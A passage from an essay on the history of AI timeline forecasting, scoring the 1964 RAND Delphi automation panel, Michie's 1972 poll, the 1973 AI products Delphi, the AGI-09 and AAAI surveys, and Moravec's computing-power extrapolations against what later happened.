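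Dreyfus made a similar mistake, but he was too pessimistic. He saw that one family of methods was failing at language and perception, and concluded that digital computers would fail at them with any method.

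## The 1964 RAND expert panel and its dates for automation

In 1964, a year before Dreyfus wrote his attack on AI for the RAND Corporation, a panel of experts there predicted when machines would translate languages, diagnose illnesses and pass IQ tests. RAND, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, had been working on ways to pool expert opinion since 1948, according to Dayé (2018). This work led to the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own.

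The method gives a group judgement without a meeting. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, says that when experts meet, a forceful person tends to dominate, and people tend to seek the group's approval and dislike abandoning opinions they have stated in public. In an early trial in about 1952, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions production by a given amount. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at first, but only about three times after five questionnaires.

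### Four questionnaires

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer applied the Delphi method to forecasts of up to fifty years. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and five writers. The breakdown has no category for computer scientists, though some of the mathematicians, such as Richard Hamming, worked with computers.

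Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. One item from the science panel, on altering genes, shows how the rounds worked:

1. The first questionnaire asked for inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The replies boiled down to 49 items, including "chemical control over heredity".
2. In the second, each member divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods to show when the event was likely to happen. From these figures the researchers worked out the year by which each person thought the chance would reach 50 per cent. The median of those years was 1993, and the middle half of them ran from 1982 to 2033.
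3. The third announced the items on which the panel roughly agreed, and asked anyone who differed to say why. Opinions on heredity were still too far apart, so the researchers asked again, this time about hereditary defects only. The median moved to 2000 and the quartile range narrowed to 1989–2015.
4. The fourth passed on a dissenter's argument that doctors would have to treat the embryo, which they could not reach. The median stayed at 2000 and the range narrowed again, to 1990–2010.

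This forecast turned out very well. In 2000 a French team reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in children born without a working immune system.

The quartile range measures only how far the experts disagreed with one another, so it can be narrow even when each expert is quite unsure of the date.

The panels were small. Gordon and Helmer received 348 completed questionnaires, an average of 14.5 per panel per round. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in its four rounds. The published percentages imply that 26 people took part in this panel, of whom only four answered all four rounds and 11 answered just one. Some participants were volunteers from the other panels.

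### Twenty-five dates for automation

The automation panel produced dates for 25 developments. The study's text gives the median date for five of them and lists all 25 in order of median date, so each of the others must fall between two known dates. In the table, a single year is a stated median, with the quartile range in brackets. An entry like "1974 to 1979" means the median lay somewhere in that span.

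| Development | Median date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold investment in computers for process control | by 1974 | on time |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–77) | largely on time for airliners, never for all aircraft |
| Direct link from shops to banks | 1974 to 1979 | first link in 1974, common from the 1980s |
| Simple teaching machines in wide use | 1974 to 1979 | late, with school computers in the 1980s |
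| Office automation that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974 to 1979 | a question for job statistics |
| Education as a respectable leisure pastime | 1974 to 1979 | too vague |
| Sophisticated teaching machines in wide use | 1974 to 1979 | late, from the 1990s |
| Libraries that look up and copy material automatically | 1974 to 1979 | late, with the web in the 1990s |
| Automated search of legal information | 1974 to 1979 | on time: Lexis opened in 1973 |
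| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | late, about 2016 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974 to 1979 | on time: London's Victoria line, 1968 |
| Automatic management decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–97) | partly: software orders stock and sets prices |
| Electronic prostheses | 1979 to 1990 | on time: cochlear implant approved in 1984 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979 to 1990 | partly: heart traces by the 1980s, general symptoms much later |
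| Mass-produced computers with "motivation by education" | 1979 to 1990 | too vague |
| Robots for refuse, housework and sewers in wide use | 1979 to 1990 | partly and late, with no general household robot |
| Tax collection from all business records, with a single deduction | 1979 to 1990 | expired as worded |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | late: 2023 for verbal questions |
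| Universal language from automated communication | 1990 to 2000 | expired |
| Law-making by automated public vote | 1990 to 2010 | expired, apart from Swiss trials of online voting |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990 to 2010 | partly and late: driverless taxis from 2020 |
| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990 to 2010 | possible on time, but readers preferred screens |
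| Direct link between brain and computer to extend intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | median passed; implants mainly help disabled people |
| International guarantees of a minimum income | 2024 (2018–2100) | a question of treaties and laws |
| Centralised wiretapping | 2024 or later | early: Edward Snowden exposed mass collection in 2013 |

Excluding the two vague items and the two about jobs and treaties leaves twenty-one. A median date marks an even chance, so about half of these events should have happened by their median dates if the panel was well calibrated. Six largely had: process control, air traffic control, legal search, automated transit, prostheses and wiretapping. Counting the first working example as enough would add the shop-to-bank link and the home newspaper, for a total of eight. The hit rate is therefore between 29 and 38 per cent, which makes the panel's dates optimistic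 but hardly absurd. This is only a rough guide because the items were not independent, and one mistaken belief, about language for example, could have made several of the dates too early.

The successes were mostly jobs in which a machine could work from neatly arranged data. Lexis, for example, found court cases by matching words, without needing to understand them. Translation was much harder, and the panel expected grammatical translation in 10 to 15 years. If neural networks achieved it in about 2016, the wait was 3.5 to 5.2 times as long as predicted. The science panel was more optimistic, predicting automated translators between 1971 and 1975.

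The panel's largest error in the other direction was about wiretapping, which its members put last on the list, after agreements to guarantee everyone in the world a minimum income. Perhaps they were judging what people would tolerate, since engineers in the 1960s could have built the equipment.

### The machine with an IQ above 150

The item closest to human-level AI changed a good deal on its way through the study.

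| Questionnaire | Replies from the panel | What the panel had to date | Median | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 10 | computers "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth" | after 2000 | upper end "never" |
| Third | 15 | a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| Fourth | 19 | the same, where "comprehends" means only that it can respond to printed questions, perhaps with diagrams | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

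Gordon and Helmer present this as an example of how clearer wording can bring agreement. But the first change also made the target easier. It replaced something close to Good's ultraintelligent machine with a test that a fairly narrow program might pass, so the panelists naturally gave an earlier date.

The shift from 1995 to 1990 is more likely to reflect learning, since the machine was nominally the same. The last questionnaire passed on an argument for an early date, that researchers would have solved problems such as generalised pattern recognition within twenty years, and this may have persuaded some members. But the note about "comprehends" also made the task easier, and at least four of the nineteen people who replied had not answered the previous round. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

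In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult intelligence test and scored its verbal IQ at 155. The panel had expected such a result to take 26 years, but it took 59, about 2.3 times as long. Because the panel worded its forecast in terms of behaviour, the forecast can be judged without deciding whether ChatGPT understood the questions.

The date is somewhat uncertain, because that version of ChatGPT could not read diagrams and its training data may have included similar questions. A score of 150 is also hard to measure, because only about one person in 2,300 reaches it and test-makers set their scales by testing a couple of thousand people. Requiring a full test with diagrams might put the date at 2025 or 2026, which would raise the ratio only to about 2.4.

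The year 2023 fell inside the third-round range of 1985–2025 but well outside the final one, so the extra round made the experts agree more closely on a worse answer. Their answer to the original, harder question has held up better, since people still dispute whether computers are the most significant intelligence on earth.

Muehlhauser's example of a vague forecast, the "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" of 2000, comes from a one-paragraph summary in this study. The item summarized by that phrase specified a test and a score, so it is among the easiest early AI forecasts to resolve.

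### The 90 per cent date

The researchers also asked three of the panels, including the one on automation, for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident that each event would have happened. For events expected by 2000, the 90 per cent date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent date, and usually between 1.6 and 2.0 times.

For the IQ machine the arithmetic is:

1990 − 1964 = 26 years to the 50 per cent date

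26 × 1.8 = 46.8 years to the 90 per cent date, or about 2011

Multiples of 1.6 and 2.0 would give dates of 2006 and 2016. AI systems missed all three dates, the central one by 12 years. An expert who followed the rule would have given such a long wait about a one in ten chance.

A single miss proves little, because one forecast in ten should miss its 90 per cent date. But the rule also implies that only about a tenth of the wait ratios should exceed 1.8. Sixteen of the scoreable automation items had medians no later than 2000. At least five of these, nearly a third, took more than 1.8 times as long as the median forecast or have already passed that point without happening (libraries, translation, household robots, tax collection and the IQ machine). The panel was somewhat optimistic in its even-chance dates and considerably overconfident in its 90 per cent dates.

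### Population and space

The results of the study's other panels help show whether automation was unusually hard to forecast. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) says that many of the study's predictions came true and gives artificial organs and oral contraceptives as examples. The contraceptives are a weak example because American regulators had already approved a contraceptive pill in 1960, and the panel gave 1970 as its date for effective birth control by pill or some other cheap and simple means.

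Population is a better test because anyone can check the numbers. The panel forecast 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion, so the forecasts were 10 and 16 per cent too low. The study's forecast for 2100 was that the population "may be of the order of 8 billion", a figure the world passed in 2022.

A simple baseline would have done better. Brown gives the starting point for the panel's estimates as 36 births and 19 deaths a year per thousand people, or net growth of 1.7 per cent. The panel's own figures imply a population of about 3.1 billion in 1963. If growth had simply continued at that rate, the population in 2000 would have been:

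3.1 × 1.017³⁷ ≈ 5.8 billion

That is about 5 per cent too low, whereas the panel's forecast was 16 per cent too low. The panel correctly expected birth rates to fall as contraception spread, but underestimated how fast death rates would fall. It expected between 10 and 17 deaths per thousand by 2050, but the rate was already about 9 in 2000. Gordon and Helmer themselves doubted the low forecast, and wondered whether the panel would have kept it after another round or two of argument.

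The space panel's forecasts were very accurate for the first few years and very wrong after that. The order of its list implies a median date between 1968 and 1970 for a crewed Moon landing, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The study's picture of 1984 includes a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and its picture of 2000 includes people landing on Mars. None of this has happened, and nobody has spent more than about three days on the Moon. The wait ratio for the base is at least 62/20, or 3.1.

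The researchers noticed that the space experts agreed closely about the next 15 years, and attributed this to the firm timetable the experts expected to keep. The Moon landing had a government deadline and a huge budget, but the lunar base had neither, and the forecasters seem to have assumed that the money would continue. A similar problem affected the science panel's median forecast of 1986 for controlled fusion power. The panel expected it to take 22 years from 1964, but it has taken at least 62, or at least 2.8 times as long.

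A forecast can also affect the event it predicts, as one panellist objected. If experts announce that a lunar base is nearly certain, politicians may think it safe to cut the budget. The study replies with a definition. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance of the event after someone announces that its chance is *x*. A consistent forecast is a number *x*₀ for which *f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀. Suppose that *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.5*x*. Announcing 80 per cent would lower the chance to 40 per cent, but announcing about 53 per cent would leave the chance at that figure. A consistent forecast is therefore possible in principle, although a panellist would need to know how people react to it.

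The IQ machine's wait ratio of 2.3 was slightly better than those for fusion and the lunar base. These are only a handful of cases, and two of the waits are still going on, but they give no sign that the panel was worse at forecasting machine intelligence than large engineering projects.

### Agreement and accuracy

When the researchers repeated a question, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original. The automation panel converged least. Its final range was 73 per cent as wide as the original, compared with 60 to 63 per cent for the science, weapons and space panels.

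On average, the panel's final range for an event was about as wide as the number of years until the median date, and the median fell about a third of the way through the range. An event 26 years away would therefore have a range of about 1981 to 2007. The range for the IQ machine, which the panel got wrong, was 1984 to 2000, or 16 years instead of 26, so the experts agreed unusually closely on that forecast.

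Estimates could converge because people with poor ones learn from the reasons that others give, or because they simply conform by moving towards the middle. Gordon and Helmer accepted that feedback puts some social pressure on panellists, but thought it milder than the pressure in a meeting.

Brown describes a 1964 experiment at RAND that directly tested the effect of feedback. Staff members answered numerical questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. One group answered four times and saw feedback from the others between rounds. A control group answered twice, with no feedback. The experimenters scored each group by adding up the absolute values of log(*x*/*T*) across the questions, where *x* was the group's median answer and *T* the true answer, so a median twice too high counted the same as one twice too low. The feedback group ended with a sharper consensus, but it was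 no more accurate than the control group was on its second answers. The control group's answers also drew together, so some of the narrowing came from asking people to think again.

In another test, Robert Campbell randomly divided each of two graduate seminars in business forecasting into two groups. All four groups forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Two used Delphi, with four questionnaires over six weeks, and two used ordinary methods and talked freely among themselves. The Delphi groups were more accurate. This is compatible with RAND's result, because Campbell compared Delphi with discussion, while RAND compared it with people working alone. Delphi's benefit may come more from avoiding a meeting than from the feedback.

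Neither experiment tested forecasts close to thirty years ahead. Somebody already knows the facts in an almanac, and a student forecasting next quarter's economy can start from recent figures. Nobody on the 1964 panel could have known whether pattern recognition was nearly solved, so more rounds gave the experts little opportunity to find the truth.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

By 1974 researchers had published hundreds of Delphi studies, and RAND, which had invented the method, published a severe critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that the method fell well short of professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. Organisers had no repeatable rule for choosing experts, whose answers were often indistinguishable from those of laymen. Questions were vague, people made snap judgements on complex matters, and the agreement at the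 end was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He advised governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until someone had shown by experiment that it worked.

Several of these criticisms fit the 1964 study. It had already conceded that perhaps a majority of its questions were ambiguous and that less informed panel members had diluted the real experts' answers. One respondent complained of "a multitude of incompetent guessers", and another predicted, as a breakthrough in behavioural science, the realisation that nobody can successfully predict the future.

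The charge of manipulation is harder to apply to the automation panel. Only four of its 26 members took part throughout, so pressure on individuals cannot explain all the convergence. This does not vindicate the method, because the turnover meant that medians from different rounds came from substantially different groups. Sackman, who had examined about 150 studies, described the claim that most Delphi results were unreliable as "suggested, but not proven".

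Supporters of Delphi replied in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many studies were poor but argued that bad applications did not discredit the method. Joseph Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was a way to reach a considered judgement on questions that science could not yet settle. Gordon and Helmer had already made a similar argument, that planners have to rely on somebody's judgement about the distant future and that the same faults are at least as bad when they consult experts casually. Later experiments supported part of this defence. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups had usually done better than ordinary discussion groups, but nearly all the tests used almanac questions or short-term forecasts.

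Coates's reply is reasonable for a study that uses a panel to collect ideas or arguments. It is less convincing for a study that publishes a median of 1990 and a quartile range of 1984 to 2000, because readers will take those figures as a measure of what the experts know.

The automation panel is most fairly compared with individual experts of its day, and it did quite well against them. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2001, and Herbert Simon thought machines would do any human work by 1985. The panel was first asked for dates in the second questionnaire. Its median date for computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth was after 2000, and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". Ten people answered this question, which the researchers then dropped as too ambiguous.

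## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2009

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence answered a question similar to the one put to RAND's ten panellists. Donald Michie, who worked in the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, reported the answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), but he said very little about how the 67 were chosen.

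### Michie's poll

The main question was how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives these results, from a table that other researchers published in 1973:

| Answer | Share | Dates implied | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 | expired, wait ratio at least 2.7 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | expired, wait ratio at least 1.1 |
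| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 | right so far |

If everyone answered, the groups had about 18, 21 and 28 members. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, says in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, which does not fit the 27 per cent. But it also describes the respondents as divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. They therefore probably picked from fixed answers, and the "almost all" claim makes sense if it means twenty years or more.

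This affects the median. If people could only choose 20 or 50, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was

20 + 30 × (50 − 27)/32 ≈ 42 years

which gives 2014.

Grace noted in *Michie and overoptimism* (January 2015) that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year answers have since failed, unless human-level AI already existed in 2022, which few people believe. The remaining 42 per cent answered "more than 50 years", which was the easiest answer to defend because it covers both someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2500.

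Respondents to the poll also estimated when "significant industrial spin-off" would come. Michie reported their answers only as a curve on a graph. A forecast of ten to fifteen years would have been about right, since expert systems such as Digital Equipment Corporation's were paying off by 1986. A reader who counts only benefits across a whole industry as significant would choose a later date.

About half of those who replied saw a negligible risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Most of the others called the risk substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. These answers can't be scored, because the question set no date and "substantial" is not a probability. They show that worry about losing control was fairly common among specialists in 1972, even though most respondents thought success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

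### The poll and the public predictions

Michie's respondents were, as a group, much more cautious than the researchers people usually quote. Simon's deadline was 1980 or 1985, Good's best guess in 1970 was 1994, and Minsky's "generation" would have ended between 1992 and 1997. At most 27 per cent of the 67 respondents shared Simon's timetable, and only about a third expected human-level AI by 1997, again assuming that the middle group's answers were evenly spread. The largest group expected it decades after any date those three had published.

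In a random sample of 67 people, a share of 27 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the optimists would still be a minority at the top of that range. The larger uncertainty is who the 67 were, because the margin of error means little if Michie, or whoever ran the poll, mostly asked friends and colleagues.

Simon and Minsky also made their forecasts earlier, between 1957 and 1967. By 1972 many researchers had seen promising programs fail on larger problems, and some of the 67 might have given shorter dates ten years earlier. But the field was never unanimous. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser describes, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was almost completely false. When Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they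 would have to wait.

Michie's article helps explain how a researcher could be excited about progress and still expect a long wait. He listed seven things that a working model of an intelligent system should do, such as making plans, recovering from errors and learning general rules from past failures. Each could be found in some experimental program, and he thought that complete models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. He treated getting from there to near-human performance as a separate question and gave no date for it. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon and back met only one of his seven requirements. He thought that walking to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine than guiding Apollo, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

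The field's reputation for wild optimism therefore rests largely on predictions by a few famous people. This is a selection effect, because magazines report a professor's promise of a thinking machine in eight years but not an answer of "more than 50 years" on a survey form. A later database of AI predictions counted Michie's whole poll of 67 people as one prediction, giving it the same weight as a single remark.

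The reputation has some basis, though. The optimists included founders of the field, and about 59 per cent of Michie's respondents gave time frames that have now passed. Michie's respondents as a group were also too optimistic, but by a much smaller factor. Their median answer has a wait ratio of at least 1.1 or 1.3, depending on how the options are read, compared with at least 3 for Simon's "any work" forecast.

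Researchers may have had reasons to give long timelines as well as short ones. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. They worried, among other things, that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the episode, argues that participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research, and that threats to their funding were part of the reason. Predicting a distant date makes it easier to put off questions about those effects, but nobody has shown that this influenced the poll.

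### The 1973 Delphi on future products

A second project avoided the difficulty of resolving questions about human-level AI by asking about products. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) started from the view that machines were still far from anything as complex as human thought. The four researchers, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, listed 21 hypothetical products and ran a Delphi study asking when a prototype of each would exist and when people could buy the product.

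Forty-one AI experts took part in the survey, including members of the council that ran the field's main international conference, according to the researchers' 1974 account in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The account gives forecast dates for prototypes of nine products. It also describes a separate workshop, where members of a local engineering society imagined advising the board of "International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc." on what to make first. They agreed that these nine products and four others were feasible and likely to be available within fifteen years, or by about 1989. This gives a rough deadline for the products to reach the market, although it came from a different group than the experts surveyed.

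| Product | Prototype expected | Prototype outcome | On the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | late 1970s | on time, for fingerprints | police systems by the mid-1980s |
| Factory robot with sight, for inspection and assembly | about 1980 | on time, in orderly settings | 1980s |
| Order taker that answers spoken questions | about 1980 | on time, with a small vocabulary | late 1990s |
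| Diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | about 1980 | partly: single tests early, whole consultations about 2024 | 2018, for one eye disease |
| Game player that can be taught any new game | 1980 | late: 1990s from coded rules, 2020s from an ordinary explanation | 1998, from coded rules |
| System that monitors information and draws its own conclusions | early 1980s | late: about 2010 | 2020s |
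| Robot tutor near the level of a human teacher | early 1980s | partly: typed lessons in programming by 1985, conversation much later | late 1990s, for algebra |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | mid-1980s | late: 2016 | 1997, with more errors |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | mid-1980s | partly: a heart in 1982, but no replacement liver | hearts from 2004, to keep patients alive until a transplant |

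Three of the nine prototypes arrived on time, three arrived partly on time and three were late. The share on time is between a third and two thirds, depending on whether the partial cases count, so these experts did at least as well as RAND's automation panel. Nine products are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and several of the verdicts depend on how literally one reads a short description.

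The order taker is a good example. By 1980 Bell Labs had a system that answered spoken questions about flights and took reservations with a vocabulary of just over a hundred words, which counts as a prototype. But the experts had said that a system for about 500 items was already possible in 1974 and that more capable ones would follow, so someone expecting a machine that could handle a full catalogue would call the forecast late.

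The typewriter is easier to judge because its description required it to keep up with normal speech and make no more errors than a human typist. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its software matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. If "mid-1980s" is taken as 1985, the wait ratio is 43/12, or 3.6. Researchers at IBM put the human error rate a little lower than Microsoft had, which would make the date slightly later than 2016.

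### From prototype to product

The market record is worse. Only two of the nine products, fingerprint systems and factory robots, were clearly on sale by 1989 in something like the form described. Of the workshop's four other products, only the automated inquiry system was a clear success, bringing the total to three out of thirteen. By the early 1980s, companies could buy software that answered typed questions about their own databases. Nobody sells the "machine-animal symbiont", which was to use an animal's brain and eyes to guide a machine. Only parts of the monitor based on a personal model of the patient's body have appeared, and "insightful" weather analysis is too vague to score.

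Part of the difference from the prototype record may come from who was asked, since the workshop's members were not necessarily AI specialists. But a gap between prototype and product is also normal, because a prototype needs to work only for patient users on a narrow task, whereas a product has to deal with strong accents, bad telephone lines and people who ask for things that are not in the catalogue. Larry Harris, whose company AI Corp. sold one of the database programs, estimated that AI products took two to five years to get from prototype to market (*AI Emerges From the Shadows*, a trade report from the expert-system years).

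His estimate fits factory robots. General Motors had a vision system for sorting castings working in its laboratory in the late 1970s and in a foundry by about 1981. The estimate is much too short for the order taker, which took more than fifteen years to go from Bell Labs' demonstration to regular use by stockbrokers and airlines. People started buying an early form of the typewriter, software for continuous dictation, in 1997, almost twenty years before any system reached the accuracy in the experts' description. They bought it because it was useful to someone who typed slowly, even though it made a fair number of mistakes.

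Economic effects depend on products and how many people buy them. A forecaster who used the Delphi's prototype dates to predict changes in offices would have been too early, even where the prototypes arrived on time. Forecasts of economic effects can also be too late, since people bought dictation products before any machine was as good as a typist.

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours, and some participants who disagreed with the approach answered half-heartedly. Participants also rated their own expertise, but experts tended to be modest and novices tended to overrate themselves. As a result, most were classed as "moderately expert", and the best-informed answers received too little weight. The researchers tried to correct for this but admitted that there seemed to be no valid way to do it.

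The list also limited the study's findings. The experts could give dates only for the items on it, which four people at two Californian laboratories had written.

### The 2009 conference on general AI

After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect within a few decades, and Muehlhauser knows of no further survey on the question until 2005. By then some researchers had begun to meet under the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the second of the main AGI conferences, for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the paper, was a leading organiser of the field.

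The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones, which The Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) lists:

- passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to pass as human
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who would be eight or nine years old
- doing Nobel-quality scientific work
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

Respondents to the AGI-09 survey were asked for probabilities, unlike those in Michie's poll. Their median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). The 90 per cent date was 66 years away, 2.1 times as far as the 50 per cent date at 31 years, which was a wider spread than the RAND panels typically gave.

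This is one of the few forecasts in the record that came true early. If Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment counts as a pass, the event took 16 years, against the median respondent's 31, which gives a wait ratio of 0.5. The event also fell between the 10 and 50 per cent dates, as events often should when forecasts are reasonable. But the result depends on the form of the test. A program that passes a five-minute test with students might fail an hour-long one with interrogators who know what to look for, and some respondents may have had the harder version in mind.

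It is less clear whether the other milestones have been reached. Current systems can do a third-grader's written schoolwork, but LeCun's complaint about robots concerns children of nearly the same age. The nearest case to Nobel-quality work is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of the Google DeepMind researchers who built it shared the 2024 chemistry prize, but they had chosen the problem and designed the system. Musk's claim of November 2026 reopened the question of whether superhuman intelligence exists.

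The survey had only 21 respondents. A 2010 blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describes it as odd that 42 per cent expected a pass on the Turing test within ten to twenty years while only 38 per cent expected third-grade ability in that time. Those figures represent nine people and eight, so the difference is one person's opinion and needs no explanation. Even in a random sample of this size, the true share behind a result of 42 per cent could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

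The sample was also not random. Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, six of them PhD students, and the rest included heads of small research organisations and a patent attorney. Someone who thinks general AI is centuries away has little reason to attend a conference devoted to building it, and AI Impacts notes that those who do attend have probably selected themselves for optimism about when it will arrive.

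A 2006 poll suggests how much the choice of respondents mattered. At AI@50, a meeting marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, 41 per cent of those who answered thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. That is a harder target than the Turing test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the 2009 respondents were far more optimistic. They were also nearer the truth about conversation, even though they were a biased sample. Much larger surveys have not produced a stable date either. According to AI Impacts, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey.

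The AGI-09 respondents' opinions about method have held up less well than their date for the Turing test. Most favoured combining many techniques over relying on one, and doubted that massive funding would help, especially if it went to only a few approaches. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion, they moved their dates by only a few years. Some forms said $1 billion because of a typing error, so the answers may not all concern the same sum. The systems that now pass the test came mostly from spending heavily on one family of techniques, large neural networks trained on text. A combined approach might have worked as quickly, but nobody has shown that it would.

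### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Mainstream researchers considered the same subject at almost the same time and were much more skeptical. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in America, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. About two dozen prominent researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, a few weeks before AGI-09. One group discussed the pace of progress and the possible loss of human control, another the disruptions that AI might cause sooner, and a third the ethical and legal problems.

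An interim report by Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, appeared that August. It recorded general scepticism about an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described, and about machines escaping human control on a large scale. The panel took nearer-term problems more seriously, such as threats to privacy and the use of AI by criminals.

This was a discussion among invited experts, so it lacked even the modest statistical value of Michie's poll. The report gave no dates or probabilities, and it doesn't show how many members shared the prevailing view or how strongly they held it. It is also unclear whether they thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely within twenty years or unlikely ever, and only the first claim could be scored by now. Some members wanted more work on the risks that most of their colleagues doubted, and the report recommended research on understanding and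 verifying the behaviour of complex AI systems.

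## Forecasts extrapolated from computing power and economic growth

The AAAI panel gave no dates, and most people who answered the earlier surveys gave dates without saying how they had reached them. A few forecasters did show their working. They assumed that human-level AI would follow fairly soon once computers were fast and cheap enough, so they could calculate a date in three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer needs to match a human brain.
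2. Extend the trend in how many operations a second a given sum of money buys.
3. Find the year in which the computer catches up with the brain.

If the brain needs *B* operations a second, the chosen budget buys *C* today, and *C* doubles every *D* years, the wait is *D* × log₂(*B*/*C*) years. Because of the logarithm, errors in *B* change the date fairly little. If the true *B* is ten times the estimate, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, or about seven years when *D* is two. Errors in *D* matter more because the whole wait is proportional to *D*.

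### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this calculation several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) dates his first written version to 1974. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers' computers could do about a millionth of that. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs.

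Moravec thought a project on the scale of Apollo could reach 10¹² in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars, but nobody funded one. By the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in about twenty years. Supercomputers did pass it in the late 1990s, but by then he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain.

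For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he started from the retina, because scientists understood what it does and robot-vision programs did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the revised calculation:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection.
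- Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the weakest. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper estimates 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10¹². Choosing between neuron count and volume can change the answer by a factor of 100.

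Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Ordinary chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions to evaluate each position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, matched a computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, but nobody had measured this, so the check shows only that the estimate isn't absurd.

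For the price, he chose $1,000, on the grounds that a human-like machine makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human. AI programs in 1998 ran on machines of about 500 MIPS, so the target was 200,000 times as fast, or 17.6 doublings away. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Each rate gives a different date:

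| Doubling time | Year in which 500 MIPS grows to 100 million |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 |
| 18 months | 2024 |
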